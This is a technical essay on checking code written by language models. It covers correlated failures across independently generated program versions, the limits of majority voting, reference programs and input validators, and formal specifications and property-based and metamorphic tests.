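It is easier for an experiment to show that versions don't fail independently than to show that they do. In an example by Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a thousand times more often than if failures were independent. Even so, a century of testing would most likely produce no joint failures.

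### Hard inputs

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation for such coincidences in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, both of their versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence predicts only the squared mean. The variance comes on top, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

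Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 50% chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on 0.0025% of them. But they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or a hundred times as many. This happens even though the versions were written separately and their failures on any given input are independent.

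Voting doesn't change the failure rate in this example, because a majority of three is also wrong on half of the hard inputs. It raises the failure rate on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 90% of versions fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 97% of the time. If a model usually misreads `sort_array`, most of its versions will fail on every list for which the two readings give different outputs.

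Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions written by two different methods, *A* and *B*. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. For language models, the practical question is whether a model from another company counts as a different method.

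### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running code. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. The specification, the 15 examples, the 200-test entry check and the million random inputs followed the original design. They wrote a new reference program to check the versions' outputs.

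Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry check, and 27 of those never failed afterwards. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. Most of that 115 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. The gap is much larger within one language, with two or more of the 17 Rust programs failing together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected five.

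The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Those counts are possible only if 16 of the programs shared the same set of failures. Using different agent systems helped a little. Failures were identical in 55% of pairs from different systems, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

Most failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this error is a mistake in geometry, and the condition as they describe it has only one reading.

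Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two others can outvote it. The remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Among the groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs. The study covers one specification, which has been public for decades, with one attempt per combination of agent, model and language.

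*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest-style programming problems, 12 models, five languages and three ways of prompting. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, and their failures are independent, they should both fail about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* of the tests. The programs in the study had many more failures in common than that, even when different models wrote them.

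They then compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of the expected gain and groups of five 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. Contest problems have precise descriptions, so ambiguous wording can't explain much of this overlap in mistakes. Part of it is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, because the comparison treats all tests as equally hard. The researchers analysed edge cases separately to limit this distortion.

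Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Different tests or better tests

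CodeT (Chen et al., 2022) used tests written by code-davinci-002, its strongest model, to select among programs written by four weaker models. The table shows how often the selected program was correct.

| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval, own tests | HumanEval, borrowed tests | MBPP, own tests | MBPP, borrowed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 44.5% | 47.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
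| code-davinci-001 | 50.2% | 52.0% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| InCoder 6B | 20.6% | 26.8% | 34.4% | 50.3% |
| CodeGen 16B | 36.7% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 60.0% |

Every model did better with code-davinci-002's tests than with its own, but those tests were also more accurate. The gains therefore don't by themselves show that a second model's tests correct the first model's misreadings. The gains were largest for InCoder and CodeGen. Test quality alone could explain this, since their own tests were the worst. Relatedness could also explain it, since the other two models are OpenAI Codex models like code-davinci-002. To separate the explanations, the experiment would have needed tests from an unrelated model that were no more accurate than the ones they replaced.

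A formula shows why accuracy can matter more than difference. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on the same case 9.8% of the time. Replacing one judge with another that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the new judge is wrong 30% of the time, the rate is 10.8%, higher than with the original pair.

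*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this trade-off with 15 open models from five families. Simple classifiers used each model's internal activity to label statements true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements labeled true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The percentages won't carry over to code, since the study used fixed statements rather than programs, but the formula applies to any two judges.

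### What disagreement proves

When a task has one right output, disagreement between two programs shows that at least one is wrong, but programs that agree may share a mistake. Comparing programs reveals more errors when the sampled programs are more varied. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their 2025 paper, tested this with ten GPT-4o programs for each MBPP task. Disagreement revealed 54% of the tasks with errors at a low temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more predictable, and 81% at a high one. Two programs per task were enough to detect 40%. Ranking 16 models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness (rank correlation 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval). Researchers can therefore use disagreement to compare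 models even when they have no correct solutions.

### Distrusting the majority

Voting is especially risky when the versions are derived from a program that may already contain the bug. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TrickCatcher, a method that searches for bugs in programs that pass all their existing tests. TrickCatcher gives a model the description and the program and asks for a repaired version if anything is wrong. It repeats the request to get several variants and discards those that fail the existing tests. A script written by the model then generates new inputs.

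One of the tasks is to print YES if three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The faulty program only checks that they add up to 17, so it prints YES for 5, 4 and 8. If seven of ten variants keep this check and three compare the numbers correctly, a majority vote would make YES the expected output and the test would miss the bug. TrickCatcher instead ignores outputs that match the original program's and uses the most common remaining output, NO, as the expected one.

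An earlier version of the method, called AID, used the same rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, explain that their variants seldom introduced new bugs but often shared the original one, so they trusted the variants that behaved differently. Asking ChatGPT directly for tests that expose a bug worked badly. When a program failed such a test, the test was right only 6.3% of the time.

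One comparison on 251 faulty C++ programs varied only the rule for choosing the expected output. With ten variants, 59% of the failing tests under TrickCatcher's rule revealed a real bug, against 48% under majority voting. But because all of those programs were faulty, a rule that favors disagreement with the program had an advantage. On correct programs, TrickCatcher with ten variants raised five false alarms per hundred inputs. A rival method that uses majority voting raised 1.7 because of wrong expected outputs, plus about 26 because its inputs were invalid. With more variants, TrickCatcher raised false alarms more often, as expected if a single deviant variant can trigger one, while the rival produced fewer wrong expected outputs.

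A variant that is wrong on some inputs can still help find a bug. Of the variants that gave the right expected output for a test that exposed a bug, 23.2% in one dataset and 15.0% in the other were wrong on some other input. But if all the variants keep the original bug, their outputs match the program's and TrickCatcher reports nothing.

### A second model and a misleading description

None of these experiments varied how clear the task description was, so they provide only indirect evidence about misleading descriptions. The best example comes from Ron and colleagues. The missile specification doesn't make clear whether a program should compare the smaller angle between two lines or the larger one that completes the circle. With limited precision, the choice changes the result in borderline cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failing programs used the larger angle, while the reference program used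 the smaller. Failures on these conditions were much less common than on the circle conditions, so a vote that included other models would usually have rejected Gemini's choice. Interpretations of the ambiguous text differed between models, whereas the geometry mistake, which had nothing to do with ambiguity, occurred across agents and languages.

We can extend the earlier calculation, which used a misreading rate of 20%, to two models whose misreadings are partly correlated. We assume that when both models misread a task, they misread it in the same way, and we ignore all other errors.

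| Correlation between misreadings | Both misread | Models disagree | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A single model would be right on 80% of tasks, so at a correlation of 0.5, agreement with a second model raises the chance of being right by only six points. No study has measured this correlation for misread programming tasks. It presumably depends on the task description. Models may well disagree about a phrase with two equally natural meanings, but if the wording leads nearly every reader to the wrong meaning, the correlation will be close to 1. A different model is also not always better at noticing a gap in the description. In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 missed the unspecified points that a second Claude had raised.

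The second model is therefore useful mainly where its reading differs from the first model's. In the middle row, the first model misreads 20 tasks in every hundred. The second model's reading differs on 8 of those, and on another 8 that the first model read correctly. A majority vote can't settle a conflict between two models, so a developer would have to find out what those 16 tasks really require. Both models share the other 12 misreadings, which would still go unnoticed.

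## Taking expected outputs from a reference program

If a trusted program for the task already exists, a developer can settle a disagreement between two other programs without asking whoever set the task. The developer runs the trusted program on the disputed input and uses its output as the expected output. A language model can still propose the inputs without supplying the expected outputs.

The one-line `sort_array` solution that adds the first and last values can serve as the reference program. If a model proposes the input `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]`, the reference returns the list in descending order, and the test expects that result. The model may have misinterpreted "sum", but that now affects only which inputs it picks. A regression test, by contrast, takes its expected output from the program under test.

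The experiment by Hamidi and colleagues suggests that a reference program can help tests detect many more faults. The test suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected almost none. The researchers identified the triggered faults by comparing outputs with a reference program's. If the tests had kept the same inputs but used the reference program's outputs as their expected outputs, they would have detected every fault they triggered.

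In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built HumanEval+ this way. They gave ChatGPT each task's reference solution and had it generate about 30 inputs. A program then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. One task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't keep the order. The original tests missed the bug, but a test with `[6,8,1]` as both lists exposed it.

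### Why an accepted program is evidence

Many reference programs come from programming-contest websites such as Codeforces. The people who set a problem also prepare hidden tests, and the site accepts a contestant's program only if it passes them all. A contestant who misread the problem would fail any hidden test where the misreading changes the output. An accepted program therefore provides grounding, meaning information about the task from outside the model that wrote the code and tests.

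*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) takes expected outputs from C++ solutions written by people. The model receives the problem and one such solution, labelled as the trusted oracle, and proposes up to 50 permitted inputs. An input exposes a wrong program if the reference solution runs normally on it while the other program crashes, exceeds the time limit or gives a different output.

A reference program that passed the hidden tests may still be wrong on inputs those tests didn't cover, which are the inputs new tests are supposed to explore.

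HumanEval's reference solutions had this problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared the outputs of the old and new versions. They found 18 defects, equal to 11% of the problems. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten should check whether a date is valid. In simplified form, it rejects a date if either of these conditions holds:

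```python
month in months_with_31_days and day < 1 or day > 31
month in months_with_30_days and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the second condition holds for any day above 30, whatever the month. The solution therefore rejects 31 December 1999 and every other date on the 31st. A test that took its expected output for one of these dates from this solution would fail every correct program. None of HumanEval's original tests revealed the mistake. The comparison could also have missed errors that the old and new solutions shared.

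A stronger kind of reference program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. *VeriContest* (2026) takes expected outputs from such programs, with an average of 246 tests per problem. The proof rules out bugs only relative to the specification, so *VeriContest* also checks the specification against wrong outputs, mostly generated by running altered versions of the program, and revises any specification that accepts one. This check reveals specifications that are too loose, but it wouldn't reveal a misreading of the problem that the specification and the program share.

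### Slow programs written by a model

If no trusted program exists, a model can write the reference itself. *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for contest problems, which are often hard only because the program has to be fast. Without a time limit, a brute-force program can try every possibility and pick the best.

In one problem, mechanics repair cars in parallel. A mechanic of rank *r* needs *r* × *n*² minutes to repair *n* cars, and the task is to find the shortest time needed to repair all the cars. With ten cars and mechanics of ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1, a brute-force program can try all 286 ways to divide the work and find that the shortest time is 16 minutes. The program would take far too long on the largest permitted inputs, but its answers on small ones can expose a mistake in a faster program.

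The researchers asked ChatGPT for both kinds of program and ignored time limits when judging whether the answers were right.

| ChatGPT's success rate | LeetCode | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force program | 88.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Efficient program | 41.2% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

They then used the brute-force programs to choose among 1,000 Codex programs for each CodeContests problem. The first choice was correct on 5.6% of problems, compared with 2.1% when CodeT chose from the same programs. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model, since ChatGPT wrote the brute-force programs while Codex wrote CodeT's tests.

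Asking for a simple algorithm doesn't help in the HumanEval column, because those tasks seldom require a clever one. A brute-force `sort_array` could try every ordering of the list until it found the right one, but its author would still have to decide which values to add. In the earlier calculation, brute force reduces the rate of slips but doesn't change *m*, the rate of shared misreadings.

ALGO's one protection against misreadings is the worked examples in the problem description, which SEP also relies on. The model has to keep writing new reference programs until one passes every example.

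Later systems still use model-written references. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a card-game problem that Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't solve directly. Its brute-force program gave correct outputs for up to ten cards per row, but the problem allows up to 200,000. *CP-Agent* (2026) also prompts a model for a "straightforward, brute-force (but correct)" program.

In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model invents a new problem and writes both a fast and a brute-force solution. The system keeps the problem only if the two solutions agree on all the tests, and 94% of the problems it kept were correct. Because the model wrote the problem, it can't misread another author's intention, but both of its programs can still fail to match the problem statement. *rStar-Coder* (2025) has no trusted reference program. It accepts an output when most of the generated solutions return it, so it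 has the same weakness as DuET's majority vote.

### Inputs that the task forbids

Even a perfect reference program is reliable only on inputs that the task permits. The `sort_array` description promises non-negative numbers. Suppose two C++ programs both add the end values correctly but decide on the order in slightly different ways:

```cpp
bool descending = (sum % 2 == 0);   // program A
bool descending = (sum % 2 != 1);   // program B
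```

For non-negative sums the remainder is always 0 or 1, so the programs agree. On the forbidden input `[-5, 1, 2]`, the first and last numbers add up to −3, and in C++ the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1, so program A sorts in ascending order and program B in descending order. Both are correct, because the task doesn't define what should happen with negative numbers.

If program A is the only reference, the test will expect the ascending list, and program B will fail. The result won't show that the input was invalid. If program B also has a real bug elsewhere, the test will appear to have found it.

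Correct programs can give the same output for an input that breaks the problem's rules, and this happened often in CodeContests, the collection of contest problems released with AlphaCode. Contest sites don't publish all their hidden tests, so Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, made more by changing numbers and characters in existing inputs. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, later checked all 1.18 million generated tests against the problems' rules and found that only 67.1% followed them.

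So agreement among 30 correct programs doesn't show that an input is valid, or even that other correct programs will agree. Suppose that each invalid input makes 2% of correct programs go wrong. A panel of 30 would agree on such an input 55% of the time. If a problem's tests include 100 of these inputs, and programs go wrong on each one independently, only 13% of correct programs would pass every test.

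Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems on which the CodeContests tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. The two main reasons they give are that some test inputs are invalid and that some problems have several right answers, while the test accepts only the reference program's answer. For example, a list of jobs in which some must come before others can have a huge number of valid orders. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) also reports both causes, and reports that 35 of 122 test problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

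### Checking the inputs

The usual remedy is an input validator, a program that checks an input against the rules in the task description. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) uses a validator to check the input and a trusted solution to check the output. A validator for `sort_array` would need only one line to reject negative numbers. A longer one in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) checks that a network has no loops or duplicate connections, that every point is connected, and that each value lies between 1 and 10¹⁸. The range check caught a test containing a 0.

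People can write these rules by hand, as Liu and colleagues did for 83 of the HumanEval tasks. For thousands of problems, researchers usually have a model write them, and it can make mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe two common ones. If the model understands a rule but codes it wrongly, the validator may reject valid inputs, and running it on the sample inputs in the problem description will often reveal this. If the model overlooks a rule, the validator accepts invalid inputs. The samples are all valid, so they can't expose that mistake, and the researchers had no automatic way to find it.

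Zhou and colleagues try to catch validators that are too lenient. Their model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule, then writes three candidate validators. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. But the same model labels the inputs, so a rule that it overlooks every time will be missing from both the validators and the labels. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) also have a model attack each validator with invalid inputs that it might accept and valid ones that it might reject. They reviewed by hand every validator that this process changed, and experts had to write or repair the checking programs in fewer than 5% of cases.

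It is hard to tell how many wrong verdicts invalid inputs cause. When Zhou and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on 7,538 problems, the tests rejected 46.3% of correct submissions. Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs first, and the remaining tests rejected only 1% of correct submissions on problems that a judge can mark by comparing outputs. Much of this gap must come from differences in the problems or the set-up, because the CodeContests+ tests rejected 31.6% of correct submissions in one study and about 4% in the other, even though nearly all their inputs were already valid.

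Invalid inputs can also make a test suite look better than it is. When Shi and colleagues removed the few invalid inputs left in CodeContests+, the share of wrong programs the tests rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had failed only because of inputs they were not required to handle.

### How a single reference inflates results

This effect can be much larger when a method searches for inputs that make many programs fail. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured it on contest problems with exact outputs. Each problem had at least three accepted Python programs and real submissions that the contest site had rejected.

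The researchers analysed three groups of tasks separately. They had used 142 development tasks while designing their method. For 114 external tasks from a collection called TestCase-Eval, they fixed the procedure before generating any tests. They kept another 138 tasks for a later experiment on feedback. The models were a lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, with its reasoning mode switched off. They ran each model three times with different random seeds.

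In a single call, a model read the problem and up to three worked examples and wrote up to three complete tests. The researchers first compared its expected outputs with the accepted programs' outputs, using only inputs on which all the accepted programs ran and agreed. The 7B model's outputs matched 27.79% of the time on the external tasks and 44.16% on the development tasks. The 9B model's outputs matched 50.12% of the time on the external tasks and 58.90% on the development tasks. Both models are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

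For the rest of the study, the researchers discarded the models' expected outputs and used the outputs of one accepted program instead. They compared a single call with an "evolved" version that added six mutations of the model's inputs. Each method used half of the faulty programs to select at most three tests, and its score was the share of the other half that those tests rejected.

Only then did they run the remaining accepted programs. If any of them failed on a test's input or disagreed with the reference's output, the researchers deleted the test and didn't replace it. Writing *K*₁ for a method's score with one reference and *K*_A for its score after this audit, they defined the inflation of the gain from evolution as

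[*K*₁(evolved) − *K*₁(single call)] − [*K*_A(evolved) − *K*_A(single call)].

The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column compares evolution with resampling, which replaces the six mutations with two more independent calls to the model and has the same maximum of nine inputs.

| Tasks and model | Gain from evolution, one reference | Gain after the audit | Inflation | Lead of resampling over evolution, after the audit |
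|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, 7B | 10.58 | −0.02 | 10.60 | 18.83 |
| Development, 9B | 13.38 | −1.47 | 14.85 | 9.72 |
| External, 7B | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 | 10.91 |
| External, 9B | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 | 6.01 |

Nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared. A second accepted program alone removed most of it, cutting the gains to between 3.60 and 4.32 points. With one reference, evolution came out slightly ahead of resampling for the 9B model, within the margin of error, but resampling led by 4 to 6 points when a second was added. Resampling needed three model calls instead of one, so the comparison matched the number of inputs but not the number of model calls.

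### A placebo for execution feedback

Many systems show a model the results of its earlier tests and ask for better tests. Liang and colleagues tested whether the content of that feedback helps. Over three rounds, the model saw its previous inputs, which faulty programs each input had caught, and which were still uncaught. It saw code names for the programs but not their source or outputs.

An improvement could come from the feedback itself or from the longer prompt and extra rounds. To separate these effects, the experiment included a placebo with the same format and number of rounds. The placebo reported the same number of caught programs but randomly reassigned which input had caught which program. If those details matter, real feedback should produce a larger improvement than the placebo.

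The table shows differences in the audited score, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Tasks and model | Placebo minus independent calls | Real feedback minus placebo |
|---|---|---|
| External, 7B | −6.24 | +0.13 (−1.56 to 1.80) |
| External, 9B | +3.23 | −0.50 (−2.13 to 1.08) |
| Held-out, 7B | −11.39 | +1.99 (0.08 to 3.88) |
| Held-out, 9B | +4.47 | +0.28 (−1.41 to 2.03) |

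The placebo had nearly the same effects as the feedback. The smaller model did worse with both, and the larger one did better. Without the placebo, the feedback would have seemed to cause these changes. The 7B model probably did worse because only about a quarter of its replies in the later rounds had a usable format, compared with about 80% for the 9B model.

For the held-out tasks, the researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points wouldn't matter in practice. They would call the two kinds of feedback equivalent only if the whole interval lay between −2 and 2, and call real feedback better only if the whole interval lay above 2. Neither model's results met either condition. The 9B model missed equivalence by 0.03 points. With the 7B model, real feedback's advantage of 1.99 points disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of usable inputs, leaving a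 difference of −0.30.

The result is therefore inconclusive, and the researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the design. They devised the placebo after seeing how real feedback performed on the external tasks. They had planned to require 20 faulty programs for each held-out task, but too few tasks qualified, so they lowered the minimum to 18 before running the models. The placebo still told the model how many programs it had caught, so the experiment doesn't test whether that total is useful.

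### What a panel can miss

Accepted programs can disagree even on a valid input, because one of them has a bug or runs out of time on a difficult case. Liang and colleagues therefore had two doctoral students in software engineering independently judge whether 300 of the 1,110 disputed inputs were valid. The students saw the problem, its examples and the input, but not how the programs had behaved or which method had produced the input.

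After weighting the sample to represent all the disputed inputs, the researchers estimated that both students would judge 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid. This is evidence that invalid inputs were the main source of the inflated gains. Both students judged 18 of the sampled inputs valid. Their own answers supported the reference program in 13 of these cases and another accepted program in one, and didn't clearly support either side in the other four.

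Both students judged about 2% of the disputed inputs from evolution valid, compared with 28% from resampling, although the resampling figure comes from only 50 inputs. Evolution mutates inputs without regard to the problem's rules, whereas resampling uses a model that is given those rules to write new inputs. The audit therefore deleted more good tests from resampling, so resampling's lead may be larger than the table shows.

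The students looked only at inputs on which the accepted programs disagreed. Programs in a panel can also give the same output for an invalid input, as the CodeContests figures show, or the same wrong answer for a valid one. They all passed the same hidden tests, so they can all contain a mistake that those tests miss. Separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, so shared mistakes are more likely than they would be if the programs failed independently. Still, every program in the panel has passed tests from the problem's author, a check that adding more model-written programs does not provide.

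The method also needs a task that somebody has already solved. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have public descriptions and known solutions, which is plenty for building benchmarks. In ordinary development, a trusted program may exist when someone wants to speed up old code or translate it into another language, but there usually isn't one for a new feature.

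## Checks that do not need an expected output

A developer building a new feature, with no trusted program to run, can still reject some results without knowing the right one.

### Crashes, type errors and timeouts

Crashes, outputs of the wrong type, programs that never finish, and attempts to use memory the program doesn't own are errors under almost any reading of a task. Implicit checks for these errors still work when a model misreads the description, but they don't show which reading is correct.

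Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a logic bug as a conflict between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. Because the rules are implicit, a model has to infer what the software should do before it can recognise a violation. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

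### Proving that no input causes a crash

Fuzzing, the usual way to look for crashes, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. It checks only the inputs it tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

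All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, so they already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed generated data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned 239 of these tests into formal statements that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

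OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude didn't have to decide what the libraries should do, because the statements to prove came from existing tests and from the general rule that programs shouldn't crash. If a fuzz test contains an assertion about the library's results, the proof covers that too. Without such an assertion, a proof of this kind would hold for `sort_array` under either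 reading.

### When a model writes the specification

To prove that a program returns the right output, somebody has to state formally what the right output is. A model that misreads the `sort_array` description might write this specification for a list *a*:

result = *a* in descending order if *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ is even, and in ascending order otherwise.

The program that adds every value meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The proof would cover every possible list, but whether the program is right would depend on whether the specification is right, so the oracle problem now applies to the specification. However, someone who knows the task can spot the mistake more easily in one formula than in hundreds of expected outputs.

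Some specifications come from outside the model. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method for compressing data, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. For another proof, about an interpreter for part of the Python language, the researchers compared that interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

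*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the verification company Runtime Verification, gives an example of a specification error that goes unnoticed. Researchers asked a model to translate into formal mathematics the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right value is 45, since 3^(*x*+2) is nine times 3^*x*. The model's translation restricted *x* to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

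Faulty code can mislead a model writing specifications, much as it misleads one writing tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for incorrect C programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was syntactically valid and consistent with the requirement. Many of the specifications made the incorrect program fail verification, which at least warns the developer. Less often, the verifier accepted the incorrect program, usually because the specification repeated the program's mistake rather than because it was too weak. The exact rates are uncertain because many specifications by GPT-5.5, the model with the most inconclusive results, were too complex to classify.

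Having a model review its own specifications filters out some of the bad ones. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 527 compilable specifications for Codeforces problems. The researchers checked them against real test cases and also asked the model to judge them, showing it the problem statement and a few of the test cases.

| | Model judges it correct | Model judges it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
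| Specification agrees with the tests | 310 | 26 |
| Specification contradicts a test | 49 | 142 |

Of all the specifications, 36% contradicted a test, compared with 14% of the 359 that the judge approved. The judge still approved about a quarter of the specifications it should have rejected.

*VerusEval* (2026) describes how to check a specification with concrete cases. The specification must accept right outputs for valid inputs, reject wrong outputs for valid inputs, and reject invalid inputs. In the cases with wrong outputs, it must also accept the input as valid. Otherwise it could pass by excluding inputs that it should cover, and a specification with an impossible condition, such as 3^*x* = 5 for a natural number *x*, would reject every wrong output. A single case with the input `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` and the descending list as its right output is enough to expose the mistake in the `sort_array`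 specification. *VerusEval* takes its right outputs from a reference program. A new feature usually lacks one, but a worked example from the task's author could supply the right output instead.

### Properties and metamorphic relations

A specification doesn't have to determine the whole output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define a property as a condition *P* that a program *f* must satisfy on every valid input:

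for all *x*: if *x* is valid, then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

A property-based test generates many inputs and checks the condition on each. This one, for the Python library Hypothesis, checks that `sort_array` returns a sorted rearrangement of its input:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=0)))
def test_sorted_rearrangement(xs):
    assert sort_array(xs) in (sorted(xs), sorted(xs, reverse=True))
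```

Hypothesis draws 100 lists by default. If the test fails on one, Hypothesis looks for a smaller list that also makes it fail, which makes the bug easier to understand. The setting `min_value=0` excludes negative numbers, which the task forbids.

The test would catch a program that drops a value. Naziri and colleagues point out that checking only the order would miss this error, because the remaining values can still be in order. But the test accepts both ascending and descending lists, so a program that correctly implements either reading of `sort_array` passes on every input.

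A metamorphic relation links the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a tester can check a sine function without knowing the sine of 1. Since sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) for every *x*, the function's results for 1 and π − 1 should match, apart from rounding. *METAMON* (2025) gives the example of squaring, where a number and its negative must have the same square. This check catches a function that doubles its input by mistake, because it returns 6 for 3 and −6 for −3, but it misses a function that returns the square plus one.

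Sine also shows that a relation can depend on how the tester interprets the task. Suppose a programmer assumes that the angle is in degrees when the task means radians. The relation sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) holds in both units, so it can't reveal the mistake. But sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) fails, because a function that works in degrees returns about 0.017 for 1 and about 0.037 for π − 1. A tester who also assumed degrees would have written 180 − *x* instead of π − *x*, and the faulty function would have passed.

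For `sort_array`, a relation that separates the readings is that changing a middle value by one must not change the sort direction. Here the second value changes from 4 to 5:

| Input | Adding the ends | Adding everything |
|---|---|---|
| `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` | 8, descending | 21, ascending |
| `[2,5,3,0,1,5,6]` | 8, descending | 22, descending |

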